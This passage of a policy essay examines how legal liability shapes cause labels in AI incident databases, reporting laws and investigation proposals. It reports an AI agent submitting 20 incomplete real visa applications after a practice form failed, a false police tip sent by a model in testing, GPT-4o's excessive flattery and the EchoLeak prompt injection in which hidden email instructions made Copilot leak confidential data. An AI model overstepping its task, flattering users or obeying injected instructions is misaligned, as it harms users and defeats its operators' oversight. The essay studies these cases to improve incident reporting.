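The result would show that legal material affects labels, but not that it makes them worse. In Arkansas, an algorithm wrongly calculated the hours of home care for disabled people. According to CSET, neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. A coder who never saw the court papers would miss the best evidence of a design fault. The researcher should therefore ask independent engineers to judge a sample of the incidents with good technical evidence. The researcher should also remove an equal amount of non-legal text from another set of files, in case coders choose "operator" less often simply because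 they have less to read.

A stricter version would keep the facts the same and change only the complaint. In half the files, the complaint would allege that the hospital's staff were negligent, and in the other half, that the software company sold a defective product.

### Comparing places when one changes its law

Cutting out the court papers can't restore a report that engineers never wrote, or undo a lawyer's changes to a press statement. To detect those effects, a researcher needs the law itself to change in one place while it stays the same in a similar place. Suppose Country A introduces strict liability for developers and Country B doesn't, with these invented results:

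| Share of incidents labelled "operator" | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 55% | 43% | −12 points |
| Country B | 52% | 48% | −4 points |

Country B's 4-point fall is an estimate of how much Country A's share would have fallen without the law, because of scams, new coding methods or shifts in press interest. Subtracting it from Country A's change gives an estimated effect of −12 − (−4) = −8 points. This works only if the two shares would have moved in parallel without the law, so the researcher should check that they did for several years before it. The same coders should label all the incidents together, with dates and places hidden where possible. They should also use categories that exist throughout the period, since a reform can abolish a category, as New Zealand's did.

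Other changes could coincide with the law. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft template for incident reports includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which invites an answer about the system rather than its operator. If Country A adopted such a form in the same month as its liability law, this comparison couldn't separate their effects. Country A's law could also affect Country B's records if a developer worded a statement carefully because of the law and issued it worldwide. The comparison would then understate the law's effect.

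A change in behaviour could also hide a change in labelling, as in the invented example about small aircraft, so independent investigators would have to re-examine a sample from each country and period.

The comparison would also need about 2,400 incidents to distinguish an 8-point effect from zero, with about 600 in each country before the change and 600 in each afterwards. That is more than the AI Incident Database appears to hold for all countries and years. The OECD monitor is larger, and Popchanovska and colleagues took 7,027 entries from it, but they found no reported response in 2,479 of the articles.

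## Which changes would make cause labels less dependent on liability?

Editors of AI incident databases can record what happened separately from who is in legal trouble, though they can't change who is liable for a harm or force a company to release its logs.

### Separate fields for cause and law

In the invented case of the wrong dose, suppose the patient is suing the hospital for negligence and a newspaper quotes the software company as saying that the clinician did not verify the dose. An editor working from that story might record the main cause as "human error: nurse did not verify dose".

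A longer entry would list every contribution to the incident that the sources support. For each one, it would record who supplied the label, what evidence they used, and what stake they had in the choice of label.

| Contribution | Who supplied it, and from what evidence | Stake | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software read pounds as kilograms | hospital's spokesperson; no logs published | the patient is suing the hospital | potential |
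| The nurse gave the dose without recalculating it | software company; the patient's chart agrees | the patient could also sue the company | known |
| The hospital had dropped its second check | nurses' union; a hospital memo in the newspaper | the union represents the nurse | known |

Two other fields would stay outside this table. "Role" would record that the company supplied the software, the hospital set the checking procedure and the nurse gave the medicine. "Legal status" would read "negligence claim against the hospital pending; no finding".

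If the patient had sued the software company instead, the editor would change the legal status and the stakes but could leave the contributions alone, as should be the case in a record that liability doesn't distort. This would still require the same facts to come out under both lawsuits, and a company that expects a claim may disclose less. Provenance can't recover undisclosed facts, but it would show readers that the evidence for the software error is the account of a hospital with a reason to blame the software.

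Editors would need to limit the list of causes, or it could grow to include remote factors such as the hospital's budget. They could use the database's but-for test to set that limit. Totals across causes would add up to more than 100 per cent, because this one incident would count towards software, operators and hospital management. The GMF scheme already does some of this, but only for technical failures.

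Editors could also routinely use the blind coding suggested earlier. One editor would remove the legal material but keep any technical evidence that the lawsuit uncovered, a second would code the contributions, and the first would then fill in the legal status. This won't work well for famous incidents, since a coder may already know, for example, that a jury blamed Tesla.

These changes would take up editors' time. If the longer entry took 20 extra minutes, revising 1,800 incidents would take 600 hours, and blind coding would also require a second person. Editors could start with a random sample of 300, which would take 100 hours, and see whether the totals change enough to justify revising more. Using a language model to fill in the fields would save time but would be risky, because models sometimes drop the hedges and attributions that a provenance field is supposed to preserve.

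### Tracing causes inside an AI agent

The first row of the table is only "potential" because nobody outside the company has seen the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which evidence would settle such questions for AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers, email and bank accounts. They borrow from the accident analysis behind HFACS and trace an incident back through three kinds of factor:

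- *Cognitive errors* come closest to the harm. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out an action wrongly. The term describes observable failures and doesn't assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.
- *Contextual factors* are features of the task or its surroundings, such as a vague request, a web page containing hidden commands, or access to more tools than the job requires.
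- *System factors* are the developer's choices about training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.

Under the framework, an analyst who finds a cognitive error is supposed to look for the contextual and system factors that led to it instead of ending the analysis at "the AI made a mistake".

One of their cases is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft later fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious text and that Copilot had access to an inbox that an attacker could send it to. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them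 and complied anyway. The two errors might need different repairs.

To find out, an investigator would need records that the AI incident databases almost never have:

- activity logs, including the prompts, any outside material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions;
- documents on the system, including the exact version and recent changes to it; and
- details of the tools, including what permissions the agent had and where they came from.

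In the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, these records could show what the engineers asked for, what the agent could delete, and whether it chose to do so. Ezell and colleagues propose including the less sensitive parts in the incident report and having companies keep the rest for investigators who request it.

Companies may not keep a model's inputs and outputs for long enough. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing by default. Harm can take longer than 30 days to come to light. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing the model. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until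 late September.

Full access doesn't always reveal the cause either. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part". An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. The framework also has no category for a supervisor who failed to check the agent's work. An analyst of the wrong dose would have to borrow categories from an older scheme, such as HFACS, to cover the nurse and the missing second check.

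### What the reporting laws require

Regulators could demand this evidence, but the current laws apply to few incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise.

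Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect yet. If the dosing software counts as a medical device, its maker may not have to comply until August 2028.

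The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, introduced draft guidance and a draft form for these reports. It lists early detection of risks and accountability as aims, which may be difficult to combine. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission requires little information about causes at first and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. This gives engineers time to investigate the cause and lawyers time to agree on how to word it.

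Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A 2025 draft of the EU code of practice for these models called for the reports to include the chain of events and "a root cause analysis". The final code covers the reports in Commitment 9. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records that the Commission's form of 4 November 2025 follows that commitment. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Like the similar rule for American medical devices, that statement doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff from obtaining the report.

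California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As passed in 2025, the law exempts these reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident.

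California's definition depends partly on the cause. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A developer that saw the same event as an ordinary malfunction might decide it had nothing to report. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* warns that leaving such decisions to developers, as both the EU and California do, could lead them to miss or misclassify incidents. The wrong dose probably wouldn't qualify under SB 53.

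Federal rules in the United States are mostly voluntary so far. The US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer gives an example from Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

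The agencies count actions as instructed even when the instructions are an attacker's hidden commands, so an EchoLeak attack would not by itself be a control incident. A company could therefore take an event out of the category by attributing it to an attacker, although it gains little from doing so while reporting is voluntary. The definition handles operator error better, because an event can still be a control incident when an agent exploits a setting that someone got wrong. One report could then include both the person's mistake and the agent's action.

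Congress is considering another voluntary system in H.R. 9333, the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), dated 18 June. The revised text of 20 June, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws. A flaw wouldn't have to involve harm. Companies might therefore be more willing to report flaws, because a plaintiff needs a harm to sue over. The bill calls for common categories and for norms about when to publish, but it has no provisions on admissions of fault, confidentiality or immunity.

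Its prospects are uncertain. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would make reporting compulsory, though the reports would cover dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

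### Protecting the report without hiding the evidence

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Legislators could make reports confidential, keep them out of court as Congress did for NTSB reports, or protect the people who file them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The paper suggests separate systems, for instance a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits. In aviation, the regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, also wants to keep information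 sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate, though AI companies would benefit from channels that plaintiffs can't use.

Keeping reports confidential could leave victims worse off. If the hospital's best explanation of the overdose is in a confidential report, the patient may lose a case they would have won with that report. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) makes a related complaint that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

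The law could protect a company's analysis but not the records behind it, as American patient-safety law does for hospitals. The patient's lawyer could then hire an engineer to interpret the software's logs and bug reports. This is fair to the patient only if the law also requires companies to keep the logs. It would also reassure companies less than full secrecy would.

Legislators could also make the victim less dependent on the company's account, as the new European product liability rules do through their presumptions. In the United States, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. Without some protection for reports, a law like that could make companies less candid while federal agencies are asking them for more information.

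Immunity for individuals raises a smaller version of the same problem. Aviation's waiver works because a regulator can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer usually has no licence to lose. A nursing regulator could offer a similar waiver to a nurse who reports an AI incident, since nurses are licensed. Excluding deliberate violations and crimes, as aviation does, would partly answer the objection that immunity protects wrongdoers. The waiver wouldn't stop the patient from suing the nurse, though, so the nurse might still have reason to word the report carefully.

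### An independent investigator

An outside investigator could find causes without relying on the company to record them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend an independent agency, modeled on transport investigation boards, that would establish the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. They would combine it with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each kind misses incidents on its own. For example, voluntary reporting in American healthcare left gaps and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

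An agency with the power to demand logs would address the problem of missing documents more directly than any new database field. It could identify the confusion over units even if the software company's lawyers had advised against a written report. The agency would have no damages to pay, but in aviation, investigators can still depend on a manufacturer's experts and disagree for national or professional reasons.

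Ezell and colleagues note that, in practice, regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth, and that confidential investigations need some way of informing the public. An agency could inform the public by publishing a factual summary of each case. If it investigated only the most serious incidents, we would learn little about the thousands of ordinary ones, so it could also investigate a random sample of those if its budget allowed. Researchers could use that sample to estimate how often the public databases' labels are wrong.

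### McGregor's two starting points

McGregor doubts that governments will soon collect data that increases the liability of powerful companies. He advises starting with what is politically possible.

For companies, McGregor recommends collecting incidents internally and having their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements "in a way that does not increase corporate liabilities". In the wrong-dose case, the lawyers might read the complaint and tell the engineers to display the unit beside every weight and block any dose more than 50 per cent above the usual maximum. The engineers could then fix the software without a document that describes the patient's injury or admits a defect. McGregor says this takes deliberate design, and he is working on it with Arcadia Impact. Companies already have some of the necessary contacts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident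 Reporting* (2025), OpenAI describes close coordination between its legal, engineering and safety teams.

McGregor wants investigators to recommend improvements, but interviews about cybersecurity breaches found that lawyers often told investigators not to. His method also wouldn't change the public record. The company's next version would be safer, but another company could make the same mistake with units, and a database editor would still have only the newspaper story. In the method's defense, a company that won't publish its incidents can at least learn from them, and a requirement that leaves out the patient's story might be easier to share with competitors.

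McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps them too. But a security database would leave out the wrong dose, Adam Raine's death, the Tempe crash and the mistaken arrest over a Facebook translation. An unusually large share of its incidents would also have a culprit outside the company. If governments start with security incidents because companies have less to fear from them, liability will have affected which incidents enter the official record, even if every cause label is accurate.

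As a partial answer, McGregor would label the collection as AI security-incident data, so that nobody mistakes it for a picture of AI harm in general, and broaden it once the institutions can handle a wider scope. He sees H.R. 9333 as a route to that. The revised bill covers safety flaws as well as security flaws, but on incidents it only requires NIST to bring people together to consider a voluntary process and to assess whether tracking would be worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.
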